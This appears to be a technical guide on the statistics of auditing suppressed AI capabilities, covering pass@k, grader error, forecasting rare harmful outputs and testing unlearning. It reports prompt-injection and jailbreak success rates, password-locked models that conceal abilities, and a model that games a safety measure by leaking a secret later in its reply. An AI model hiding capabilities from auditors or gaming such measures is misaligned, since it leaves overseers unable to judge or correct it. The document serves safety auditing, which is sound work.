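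Pooling of this kind works best when some tasks succeed. If every attempt at every task fails, the best-fitting curve collapses to zero and gives no indication of how high p might be. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) found that explicitly modelling a group of tasks with p at zero was particularly informative when many tasks had p near zero. In an audit of suppressed capabilities, the dispute is often over whether a task's p is zero or 0.0001, and a hundred failures are hardly enough to distinguish the two.

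### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that attempts are graded correctly. If a grader wrongly passes a failed attempt with probability ε, a model that cannot do the task will appear to have a pass@k of 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the model will seem to solve 63% of tasks at k = 100. The same grader may be accurate enough for measuring single attempts but not for an audit at large k.

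*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, measured this error by pairing images with the wrong prompts, so that any pass had to be a mistake. One automatic grader passed none of 2,108 mismatched pairs, but the upper limit on its error rate was still 0.14%. At that rate, a prompt the model always fails would have a 30.5% chance of at least one pass in 256 attempts. The arithmetic is the same as for the model, so to show that false positives add less than 5% at a given k, the auditor needs the grader to reject about 58 × k known failures without passing any. The mismatched pairs also covered only unrelated images, and the error rate could be higher for near misses, which are harder to grade.

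The same study recalculated its results with a stricter measure that counts a task as solved only if at least two of the k attempts pass. In the example with two successes in 200 samples, the chance that a random 50 contain both is 6.2%, compared with 43.8% for at least one. The stricter measure works well when errors are rare. At k = 100 and an error rate of 0.1%, it cuts the false pass rate from 9.5% to 0.5%, but at an error rate of 1%, the false pass rate is still 26%. The measure also discards genuine single successes, which an auditor looking for a dangerous skill needs to count.

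Reading the successes by hand is usually better, since there are few of them, and it matters most when a success comes only after many attempts. If p is 0.0001 and the grader's false-positive rate is 0.1%, about ten of every eleven recorded successes are false. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that later successes were less reliable when a small model attempted mathematics problems up to eight times each and a program compared its final answers with the key. Three mathematicians checked 300 of the answers that had passed. They rejected 28% when the first pass came within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Many of the rejected answers had reached the right number by faulty reasoning, so part of the problem is lucky guessing, not the comparison with the key. Two language models judging the answers rejected far fewer,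 at most 24% in the last group, so using a model instead of the mathematicians would have missed many of the bad answers.

Graders also miss real successes. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checking customer-facing agents' conversations caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If a grader recognises one success in five, each attempt is a fifth as likely to produce a recorded success, and the requirement rises from 58 × k to 292 × k.

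A standard correction exists for both kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

true rate ≈ (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader passes and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. For rare events the result depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the grader passes 12 of 1,000 attempts and has a sensitivity of 80%. With a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.25%. With 98.8%, it is zero. And as *Catching One in Five* notes, if the grader has passed nothing, no reweighting can recover what it missed. The auditor can still divide the upper limit on p by the grader's sensitivity, provided someone has measured that on real successes at the same kind of task.

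### When repeated attempts are really one attempt

The formulas also assume that the attempts are independent. They aren't if the provider or the auditor's own software caches answers, storing the first reply and returning it whenever the same prompt arrives again. A hundred failures that all repeat one cached reply count as a single failure, so the 95% upper limit on p is 95% instead of 3%. The same happens if the software starts every attempt from the same random seed.

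Partial dependence is harder to spot. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 agent attempts in 20 sessions, and the agent can read notes from earlier attempts in the same session. One wrong idea early on could spoil all 50 attempts in a session. If the auditor can't rule this out, it is safer to count only 20 attempts, which puts the limit on p at 14% instead of 0.3%. A broken tool or a server fault that lasts an afternoon can also spoil many attempts at once.

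Some software counts the wrong thing as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an evaluation that used the number of unit tests, the small checks that a program must pass, as n, the number of attempts. One submission that passed 4 of 10 tests received a pass@5 of 97.6%, and another that passed 2 of 5 received 100%. Each agent had made only one attempt, and neither had passed all its tests.

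In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend dividing the median number of distinct responses per task by the number of attempts, after finding that a temperature of zero and a fixed seed had made 100 attempts identical. A ratio near 1 shows that the text varies, but 100 rewordings of the same wrong answer would also give a ratio of 1. For tasks with a clear final answer, it therefore helps to count distinct answers as well.

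A low ratio can occur even when the attempts are independent. A multiple-choice question with four options has at most four distinct answers, however many times the model answers. At a low temperature, a model may also generate the same text repeatedly in separate random draws, and the limit on p is still valid for that temperature. The auditor has to check the logs and settings to distinguish independent repeats from caching.

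### Choosing n before the audit

1. Choose k from the threat, as well as the highest pass@k that would still be acceptable, L.
2. Decide whether the claim is about the average over the tasks or about every task. For an average, the total number of attempts over all tasks has to meet the requirement. For a claim about every one of M tasks, each task needs about

   n = k × ln(M/α) / (−ln(1 − L) × s)

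   attempts, where s is the grader's sensitivity. With k = 100, 20 tasks, α and L both at 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, this comes to about 13,000 per task. That is roughly $780 in total for short answers at 0.3 cents each, or $2.6 million for $10 agent runs.
3. Test the grader on known failures, including near misses, and on known successes. Plan to read every recorded success by hand.
4. Run a small pilot with caching off. Count the distinct responses and check that nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.
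5. Write down n and what will happen after a success. If the audit may stop early or run longer depending on the results, use a sequential method from the start.
6. If n is unaffordable, work backwards. For a single task and a perfect grader, dividing the affordable number of attempts by 58.4 gives the largest k for which unbroken failure would keep pass@k below 5%. A budget of 1,000 attempts supports that claim for someone who tries 17 times, and a budget of 100 only for someone who tries once.

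## Predicting success at budgets too large to test

An auditor who can run only 50 attempts per task may have to report how often someone who makes 1,000 would succeed. The standard estimator can't do this, because estimating pass@1,000 takes at least 1,000 samples per task. An upper limit doesn't help much either, since after 50 failures at one task, pass@1,000 could still be almost 100%. The auditor therefore has to assume something about successes too rare to appear in the audit, and forecasting methods differ mainly in what they assume. All the methods described here keep the token budget per attempt fixed, because longer attempts would change p, the chance that one attempt succeeds.

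### Why the average over tasks grows slowly

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If 100 attempts all fail with a probability of 10%, then 1,000 attempts all fail with a probability of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. An average over many tasks usually improves far more slowly. Two research groups found that it roughly follows a power law, one for mathematics problems and the other for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer harmful requests that it normally refuses:

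−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. When pass@k is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about 10^b. With b = 0.5, an unsolved share of 10% at 100 attempts would still be about 3% at 1,000.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how both patterns can hold at once. They reanalysed the two groups' records on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p far above 1/k and failed those with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with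 p below 1/k, and a few tasks with a tiny p can keep the average success rate down long after the model has solved the rest.

The exponent b depends on how common such tasks are. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears at large k if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). If every p between 0 and 1 is equally common, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). If very hard tasks are more common than that, b is smaller and the average grows more slowly. This also explains why failures fell faster than any power law for one version of Llama 3 in the jailbreak data. Attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so none of the requests had a tiny p.

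Researchers dispute whether the curve is a true power law. Feng and colleagues (2026) extrapolate one, Halder and colleagues (2026) report a crossover to exponential growth, and *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the exponent drifts as attempts increase and attributes the crossover to small sets of test prompts. A more basic problem for an audit of suppressed capabilities is that a power law of this form always approaches 100%, while the success rate of a model that lacks some of the capabilities never will. Extrapolating with one therefore assumes that the model has all the capabilities, when the auditor is trying to find out whether it does.

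### Three figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's older models, show how much a prediction depends on the assumed curve. The results are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, the security company Gray Swan measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. It used attacks from a competition among expert testers, choosing those that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%.

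If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates at 10 and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some cases are much harder than others. A power law fitted to the measured rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts 68% at 100, fairly close to the actual 63%. A power law fitted to the rates at 10 and 100 attempts predicts 82% at 1,000.

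But a different explanation fits even better. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of cases and have a 7.4% chance per attempt in the others. The success rates would then be 4.7%, 33.8% and 63.0% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and further attempts would not raise the rate above 63%. The three figures are therefore not enough to tell whether the rate at 1,000 attempts would be 82% or 63%.

The series measures how often attacks succeed, not whether a model has a suppressed capability. An agent that refuses to send money to a stranger is still able to send it, and the test measures how often an attacker can make it do so. Only the shape of the curve applies to audits of what a model can do.

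Varied difficulty also affects attackers who learn from their failures. Anthropic reports that, in a separate test on coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 without extended thinking 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200 attempts to refine the attack. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded about 75% of the time with 200 attempts, even without learning.

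### An invented audit of 100 tasks

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 100 tasks. The model cannot do 70 of them at all. Its chance of success per attempt is 0.001 on 20 tasks, 0.01 on eight and 0.2 on two. The table shows how many tasks in each group the model would solve on average.

| Tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
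| 70 with p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 with p = 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 with p = 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 with p = 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| pass@k | 0.5% | 2.7% | 9.0% | 22.6% | 30.0% |

The growth comes from different tasks at different budgets. Up to ten attempts, most of it comes from the two easy tasks. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, almost 80% comes from the 20 tasks with p = 0.001. The model would have solved only about two of those 20 in the first 100 attempts.

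Suppose the developer must add safeguards if pass@k exceeds 10%. The model's pass@k is 9.0% at k = 100 and 22.6% at k = 1,000, and it crosses the threshold at 124 attempts. A modest change in the attacker's assumed budget can therefore reverse the decision, even with the same model and perfect measurements.

In practice, an auditor who took 50 samples per task, or 5,000 in total, would see at least one success on only about six of the 30 solvable tasks. Those six would usually include both easy tasks and about three of the eight with p = 0.01, but only one of the 20 with p = 0.001. The other 19 would show no successes, just like the 70 impossible tasks, even though the result at 1,000 attempts depends largely on them.

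### Straight lines and their problems

The simplest forecast plots success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues make four criticisms of this method. First, ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent, but all the estimates of pass@k come from the same samples. For a task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k, so 50 points are not 50 pieces of evidence. Second, regression assumes that the points are equally precise, but precision changes with k. Third, some sets of tasks may not follow a power law. Fourth, where a power law does hold, it may hold only at large k. In a small sample, a term that later becomes negligible can dominate the curve and give the line the wrong slope.

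The choice of scale also affects whether a fit can predict success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues describe a line fitted to the logarithm of pass@k. Its predictions often exceeded 100% in their tests, and the researchers cut them off there before calculating errors. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues study uses the logarithm of −log(pass@k) and can never exceed 100%. The poor results for straight lines in Kazdan and colleagues' tests are therefore weaker evidence against the power law.

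Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed an alternative, which estimates how p varies between tasks and calculates the curve from that distribution. The auditor doesn't know p for a task with no successes but does know how many such tasks there are. Their method therefore uses a distribution in which the share of tasks below 1/n, the smallest success rate that n samples can register, matches the share with no successes. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight line's. The straight line needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much sampling to reach the same error.

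### The beta-binomial forecast

Kazdan and colleagues found that this method, which sorts the estimated success rates into bins before fitting the distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Their own method skips the binning and works as follows:

1. For each task, record the number of attempts, n, and the number of successes, c.
2. Assume that the tasks' values of p come from a beta distribution. Two positive numbers, v and w, determine its shape, and its density is proportional to p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(w − 1). A small v puts many tasks near zero.
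3. For any v and w, calculate how probable the recorded results are. A task's probability of c successes in n attempts is

   C(n, c) × Beta(c + v, n − c + w) / Beta(v, w),

   where Beta(x, y) is the integral of p^(x − 1) × (1 − p)^(y − 1) from 0 to 1. This is called the beta-binomial distribution.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all tasks, and choose the v and w that make the product largest.
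5. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, which gives

   pass@k ≈ 1 − Beta(v, w + k) / Beta(v, w).

The result still follows a power law at large k, with exponent v. But the fit uses the successes and failures on every task directly, so it doesn't treat overlapping estimates as independent.

The second part of the method, adaptive sampling, gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes and breaks ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator, where the best number of attempts for a task is proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1). That number is largest when p is 1/(2k), so an auditor predicting pass@1,000 would learn most from tasks with p around 0.0005 and almost nothing from tasks with p = 0.2.

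The authors tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking. They used one to about a hundred samples per problem to predict success at up to 1,000 attempts. Across models and datasets, their forecasts were closer to the recorded results than those of the other methods. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods, so a typical error was less than a third as large.

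Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts for 1,000 attempts on artificial data, using 64 problems and 256 samples in total. The beta-binomial fit had a mean squared error of 0.000017 with equal sampling and 0.000006 with adaptive sampling, or typical errors of about 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. The earlier method was off by about 17 and 5 points. However, the test was easy for the new method because the success rate p was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which is a case of the beta distribution the fit assumes, and because the true pass@1,000 was about 99.9%.

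The results on real problems are better evidence, but they do not cover everything an auditor needs. Recording 10,000 attempts per problem is too few to measure values of p below about 0.0001. The analysis also assumes that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, which excludes a user who rewrites the prompt after each failure or an agent that repairs its program after reading the error message.

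### Applying the forecasts to the invented audit

With 50 samples per task, a typical result for the invented audit would be two tasks with ten successes each, one with two successes, three with one success each and 94 with none. The next table compares the true pass@k with three forecasts from these data. Each straight-line forecast runs through the estimates at 5 and 50 attempts.

| | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
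|---|---|---|---|
| True pass@k | 22.6% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Line through log(pass@k) | 27% | 88% | 281% |
| Line through log(−log(pass@k)) | 17% | 28% | 41% |
| Beta-binomial fit | 13% | 17% | 22% |

All three forecasts are above the 10% threshold at 1,000 attempts, so all would lead to the right decision. At 10,000 attempts they range from 17% to 88%. The second line happens to come close to the truth there, but it keeps rising after the true curve has levelled off. The beta-binomial fit is too low because a smooth curve cannot reproduce the cluster of 20 tasks at p = 0.001, which produced only one success in the data. The example shows that even a method that performs well on benchmarks can be badly wrong when an audit's tasks fall into distinct groups. But it is a single invented case, so it does not show which method is best in general, and real tasks may be spread more smoothly.

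Adaptive sampling would barely help here. Moving attempts from the few tasks that succeed to all the others would give each of those only about 52 attempts instead of 50. Kazdan and colleagues likewise found little or no advantage when most tasks are difficult. Adaptive sampling helps most when there are many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. In one of their examples, half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0. Equal sampling left too few attempts to tell whether the second half was impossible or merely hard, and the forecast was too high. Adaptive sampling quickly brought the forecast close to the true value of 50%.

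Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that allows a group of tasks with p at exactly zero, which lets the forecast level off below 100%. In the invented audit, the auditors would have to estimate the size of that group from the same 94 rows of failures. Verine and colleagues propose using a fitted distribution to decide whether further sampling is likely to be worthwhile, and caution that the answer depends on how well the distribution fits.

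An auditor who does not trust any of these curves can use the same 5,000 attempts to test five randomly chosen tasks 1,000 times each. The share solved would be an unbiased estimate of pass@1,000, but its standard error would be about 19 percentage points, larger than the error of any of the three forecasts at 1,000 attempts. A useful compromise might be to test every task a little and a random few heavily, and to reject any forecast that clearly conflicts with the results from the heavily tested tasks.

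### Forecasting over many prompts

So far, each task has had one prompt. But users word their requests in thousands of ways, and p can differ for each. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, forecasts how high p will be for the most effective of many prompts. The researchers use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that one answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour being studied. This is p, with the behaviour counted as success.

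For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated this probability by choosing a specific answer and calculating how likely the model was to write it, token by token, instead of counting successes. A single pass through the model can therefore reveal a one-in-a-billion probability that would take billions of samples to measure by counting. An auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities to do this.

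Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these shares run from about one in 100 to one in 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line and extend it to the share they want, such as one prompt in 100,000. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the theory's standard distributions.

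A straight line on this plot means that log p moves towards zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the best prompt in 10,000 will have a p of about 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. Nobody in the test would have seen a success, but a user who found the best prompt in 100,000 would have an even chance of success within about 40 tries.

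Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. They did this for two Claude models and the two base models that Anthropic had trained them from.

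The Gumbel-tail forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were wrong by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If this percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

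Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one success when each prompt is used once. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. This chance can be high even when no single prompt works reliably, because small probabilities add up over hundreds of thousands of requests.

A smaller test came closer to a normal audit. The researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total, and counted those containing a keyword that marked useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But they included only substances for which the highest p among 100 prompts was below 0.5, and there is less room for a large error when p can be measured by counting.

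### When the test prompts miss the dangerous ones

Jones and colleagues took their test prompts from the same source as the prompts whose risk they were forecasting. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who start asking for new kinds of things. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on messages marked as toxic that real users had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

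Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is noise, because the ten highest scores would differ in another sample of prompts. With ten points, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second comes from the true curve bending away from the straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the test contains no example of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, and it always makes the forecast too low.

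Missing a kind of prompt in testing matters most for suppressed capabilities. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. If results on ordinary prompts give no hint of how the model reacts to the rare ones, a forecast based on those results can't predict that reaction. A password-locked model is an extreme case, since its scores on a million prompts without the password may reveal nothing about what it can do with the password.

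They propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of 14 to 60 and also reduced the worst failures. However, only someone who can change the model can do this, and the result applies to the changed model. The authors also warn that a model may learn to score well on the chosen measure without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret later in its reply. They sampled longer replies to check for this and found no leaks in the trained models.

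*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed to estimate risk for individual prompts, then uses extreme value theory to predict the risk from new prompts. Its test data were 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, randomly divided between a test set and a simulated deployment. If paraphrases of the same request ended up in both, the forecast was not tested on new kinds of request. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for the worst prompts finds failures but does not show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

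### Why no fit can show that p is zero

If the 70 impossible tasks in the invented audit had p = 0.00001 instead of zero, all 3,500 of the auditor's attempts at them (50 per task) would still fail in 97% of audits. The records, and any forecast based on them, would then be the same as if the tasks were impossible. This hardly matters at 1,000 attempts per task, where the true pass@k would be 23.3% instead of 22.6%, but at 100,000 it would be 74% instead of 30%.

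More attempts can rule out smaller values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but they can't distinguish zero from values that are smaller still. A run of n failures is certain if p is zero and has a 99% probability if p is a hundredth of 1/n. The results therefore favour zero by odds of only 100 to 99, and any firmer conclusion must come from assumptions about how p is distributed across tasks. This is also true of a fit that includes a separate group of tasks with p at zero. The fit can give an estimate that 70% of tasks are impossible, but a different curve that puts those tasks at one in a million may fit just as well.

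With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, the chance of success per attempt, p, is almost never exactly zero. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so a correct answer that fits within the token limit has some chance too. The auditor therefore needs to know whether p is small compared with 1/k, where k is the largest number of attempts that matters. An auditor who has made 50 attempts per task can say little about k = 100,000, and should state that any forecast that far out follows from the assumed curve.

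An auditor can read the probability of a correct answer directly from the model, which gives a lower bound on p. If that answer has a probability of 0.0001, then p is at least 0.0001, even if the auditor has never seen the model write it. A very low probability doesn't show that p is also very low, because the model might give the same answer in different words, and p is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings.

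## Telling recovered knowledge from lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing about a subject will still get some questions right if an auditor asks often enough, because ordinary sampling gives almost any short answer some chance of appearing. A success on the hundredth attempt may come from luck or from knowledge that the developer failed to remove, and extra attempts make both more likely. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know how often a model without the knowledge would have succeeded in the same number of attempts.

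Unlearning is a good test case because researchers know exactly what the model was supposed to forget. They can also train a second model that never saw the material and ask it the same questions.

### From one answer to the most revealing of many

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, evaluated unlearned models by sampling many answers to each question instead of taking a single greedy one. They scored how much each answer revealed and calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next one would leak information. For yes-or-no scores, this limit extends the one on p after a run of failures to cases with some successes.

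Reisizadeh and colleagues object that average scores hide what someone can get by asking repeatedly. One method they tested, NPO, trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely than they were before. The resulting model leaked on 19.0% of questions with greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. These averages are close because sampling had opposite effects on two groups of questions. Where the greedy answer was safe, sampling raised the leak rate from 0% to 10.7%, and where the greedy answer leaked, it lowered the rate from 100% to 62.4%. Someone who asks many times gains a lot from the increase and loses almost nothing from the decrease.

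The leak@k measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If every score is 0 or 1, it equals pass@k with a leak counted as a success. The two measures differ when answers can be partly right. Suppose that among 200 answers, one scores 1, one scores 0.5 and the rest score 0. A random sample of 50 includes the best answer 25% of the time, and includes the half-right answer but not the best one 18.8% of the time. The estimate of leak@50 is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.188, or 0.344.

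The researchers used three benchmarks and small open models. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, and a model with 1 billion parameters had to forget 20 of them (400 questions). MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC articles published after August 2023. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the study used the ones on biology. For MUSE-News and WMDP, the researchers used models with 7 billion parameters. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated leak@k for k up to 128.

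Top-p again mattered more than temperature on MUSE-News, although there raising either one increased leakage. A low top-p removes improbable first tokens, and the rest of a leaked answer often depends on the first token. One question was about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. When an unlearned model leaked the answer, it gave the first digit a probability of only 18%, but the probability of later characters reached 86%. That increase looks more like recovered knowledge than a lucky guess. Running the same calculation on a model that was never trained on the article would test this.

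### The results beside a never-trained control

The never-trained control for TOFU is a model trained only on the other 180 authors. An automatic scorer gave each answer 1 if it implied the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows leak@k at temperature 1 with no top-p limit.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
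| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Never-trained control | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

The control's score rises from 16.9% to 62.2% as the number of attempts, k, grows, even though it was never trained on the 20 authors. Many of the questions can be guessed, such as which genre an author writes in, and the scorer may also mark some wrong answers as correct. A score that grows with k therefore doesn't prove that a model retained knowledge.

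NPO's rise from 20.6% at k = 1 to 74.5% at k = 128 greatly overstates how much knowledge it retained, because the control, which has none of that knowledge, reaches five-sixths of the final score. The evidence of retained knowledge is the gap between NPO and the control, which grows from 3.7 percentage points to 12.3. The original model's lead over the control also grows, from 11.9 points to 26.4. NPO therefore keeps about 31% of the original lead with one attempt and 47% with 128, so more attempts do uncover more retained knowledge.

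A gap of 12.3 points would be almost four standard errors if the 400 questions were independent, but they are not quite independent because 20 questions concern each author. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the sampling for one model 25 times and found that leak@128 varied by less than a percentage point. This measures the variation from random sampling, but not from the choice of questions or chance differences between training runs.

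BLUR-NPO, a variant that treats forgetting and keeping as separate, ranked goals, scores below the control at every k. LoUK, another method, starts much lower and climbs faster. The last doubling of attempts added 12.2 points to its score and 5.7 to the control's. LoUK would probably have overtaken the control by k = 256, but an auditor who stopped at eight answers would have seen no sign of this.

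Decoding settings can also change whether an unlearned model leaks more than the control. With greedy decoding, BLUR-NPO leaked on 9.5% of questions and the control on 8.3%. With sampling at temperature 1, BLUR-NPO averaged 11.1% and the control 16.8%. An auditor who compared a sampled unlearned model with a greedy control would be measuring the effect of sampling as well as unlearning.

A model that scores below the control on average may still remember some facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which field a fictional author's books focus on. The most revealing of BLUR-NPO's 128 answers was leadership, which is correct, while the control's most revealing answer was psychology. One question is weak evidence, especially when the answer is a common subject, but the example shows how an average could hide a few remembered facts.

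Comparing the models question by question can reveal such cases. Suppose the unlearned model answers a question correctly in 6 of 200 attempts and the control in none of 200. If both models had the same chance of success per attempt, all six successes would come from the unlearned model only 1.5% of the time. That is fair evidence if the auditor chose the question in advance. But if 400 questions each had six successes divided at random between the models, about six questions would show this pattern by luck. An auditor who searches for the largest differences therefore needs to confirm them with new samples.

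On MUSE-News, the control wrote several of the "forgotten" answers. One question asks which bus route number will replace 666 on the way to Hel, in Poland. The control's greedy answer was a string of meaningless codes, but one of its 64 sampled answers gave the correct number, 669. With 128 attempts on other questions, it also correctly gave the number of job cuts at Vodafone (11,000) and the amount of data hackers had stolen from a weapons maker (100 gigabytes). These are natural guesses, since 669 is close to 666 and the other two are round figures. The paper's charts for this benchmark include the control, but its table of scores omits it, so someone who reads only the table could mistake all the growth in scores for leakage.

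Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that "almost all existing unlearning methods fail to achieve true forgetting in practice". Comparison with the TOFU control supports this for GradDiff and NPO, but the averages do not support it for BLUR-NPO, or for LoUK up to k = 128. They count unlearning as successful if the score is low at k = 1 and grows slowly as k increases. The control has nothing to forget, yet it does poorly on both criteria, scoring 16.9% at k = 1 and growing faster than BLUR-NPO.

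Their standard is easier to defend if the aim is to keep a piece of information out of the model's answers altogether. A person whose private details appear in an answer may not care whether the model remembered or guessed them. But someone who reads 128 different answers learns little unless they can recognise the right one. They could also get many of the same guesses from a model that never saw the data.

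### Scores far below the control

RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, samples many answers from the unlearned model, adds the leaking answers to the material to be forgotten, and retrains the model. At k = 128, RULE-GradDiff leaks on 4.1% of questions, compared with 62.2% for the control. It therefore gives right answers much less often than a model that never knew them.

A model could do this by recognising the right answers and avoiding them, as people do when they score far below chance on a multiple-choice test. RULE trained on the same 400 questions as the test and used the same automatic scorer to choose which answers to suppress. The trained model may therefore contain a lot of information about which answers are right, in the form of a tendency not to give them.

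The MUSE-News results fit this explanation. There, the researchers trained on newly written questions that did not overlap with the test. RULE's score still rose from 0.15 to 0.68 between k = 1 and k = 128, while BLUR-NPO's rose from 0.12 to 0.79. The model and scoring also differed from those used for TOFU, so this is only weak evidence that the near-perfect TOFU result depends on having trained on the test questions.

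Other explanations don't require any hidden knowledge. A model makes no lucky guesses if it always answers "I don't know", always gives the same wrong answer, or produces nonsense. General damage is unlikely for RULE-GradDiff, which scored 0.397 on the authors it was meant to remember, slightly above the control's 0.382. It could still give evasive or incoherent answers about the 20 forgotten authors, and only reading those answers would show whether it does.

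Whether such a low score is good depends on the purpose of the unlearning. A developer who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data should worry about scores well below the control, as well as scores well above it. A developer who only wants to keep the facts out of ordinary answers may be satisfied with a low score. An auditor of suppressed capabilities should be less satisfied, because fine-tuning may restore knowledge that the model still has but does not show.

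### Multiple choice and other guessable answers

Chance alone can produce high scores when there are few possible answers. A model that picks at random among four options has a 3/4 chance of being wrong on each attempt, so the chance that it is right at least once in k attempts is 1 − (3/4)^k. That is 90% after eight attempts and 99% after 16. The next table gives the same calculation for other formats, assuming that every answer is equally likely.

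| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
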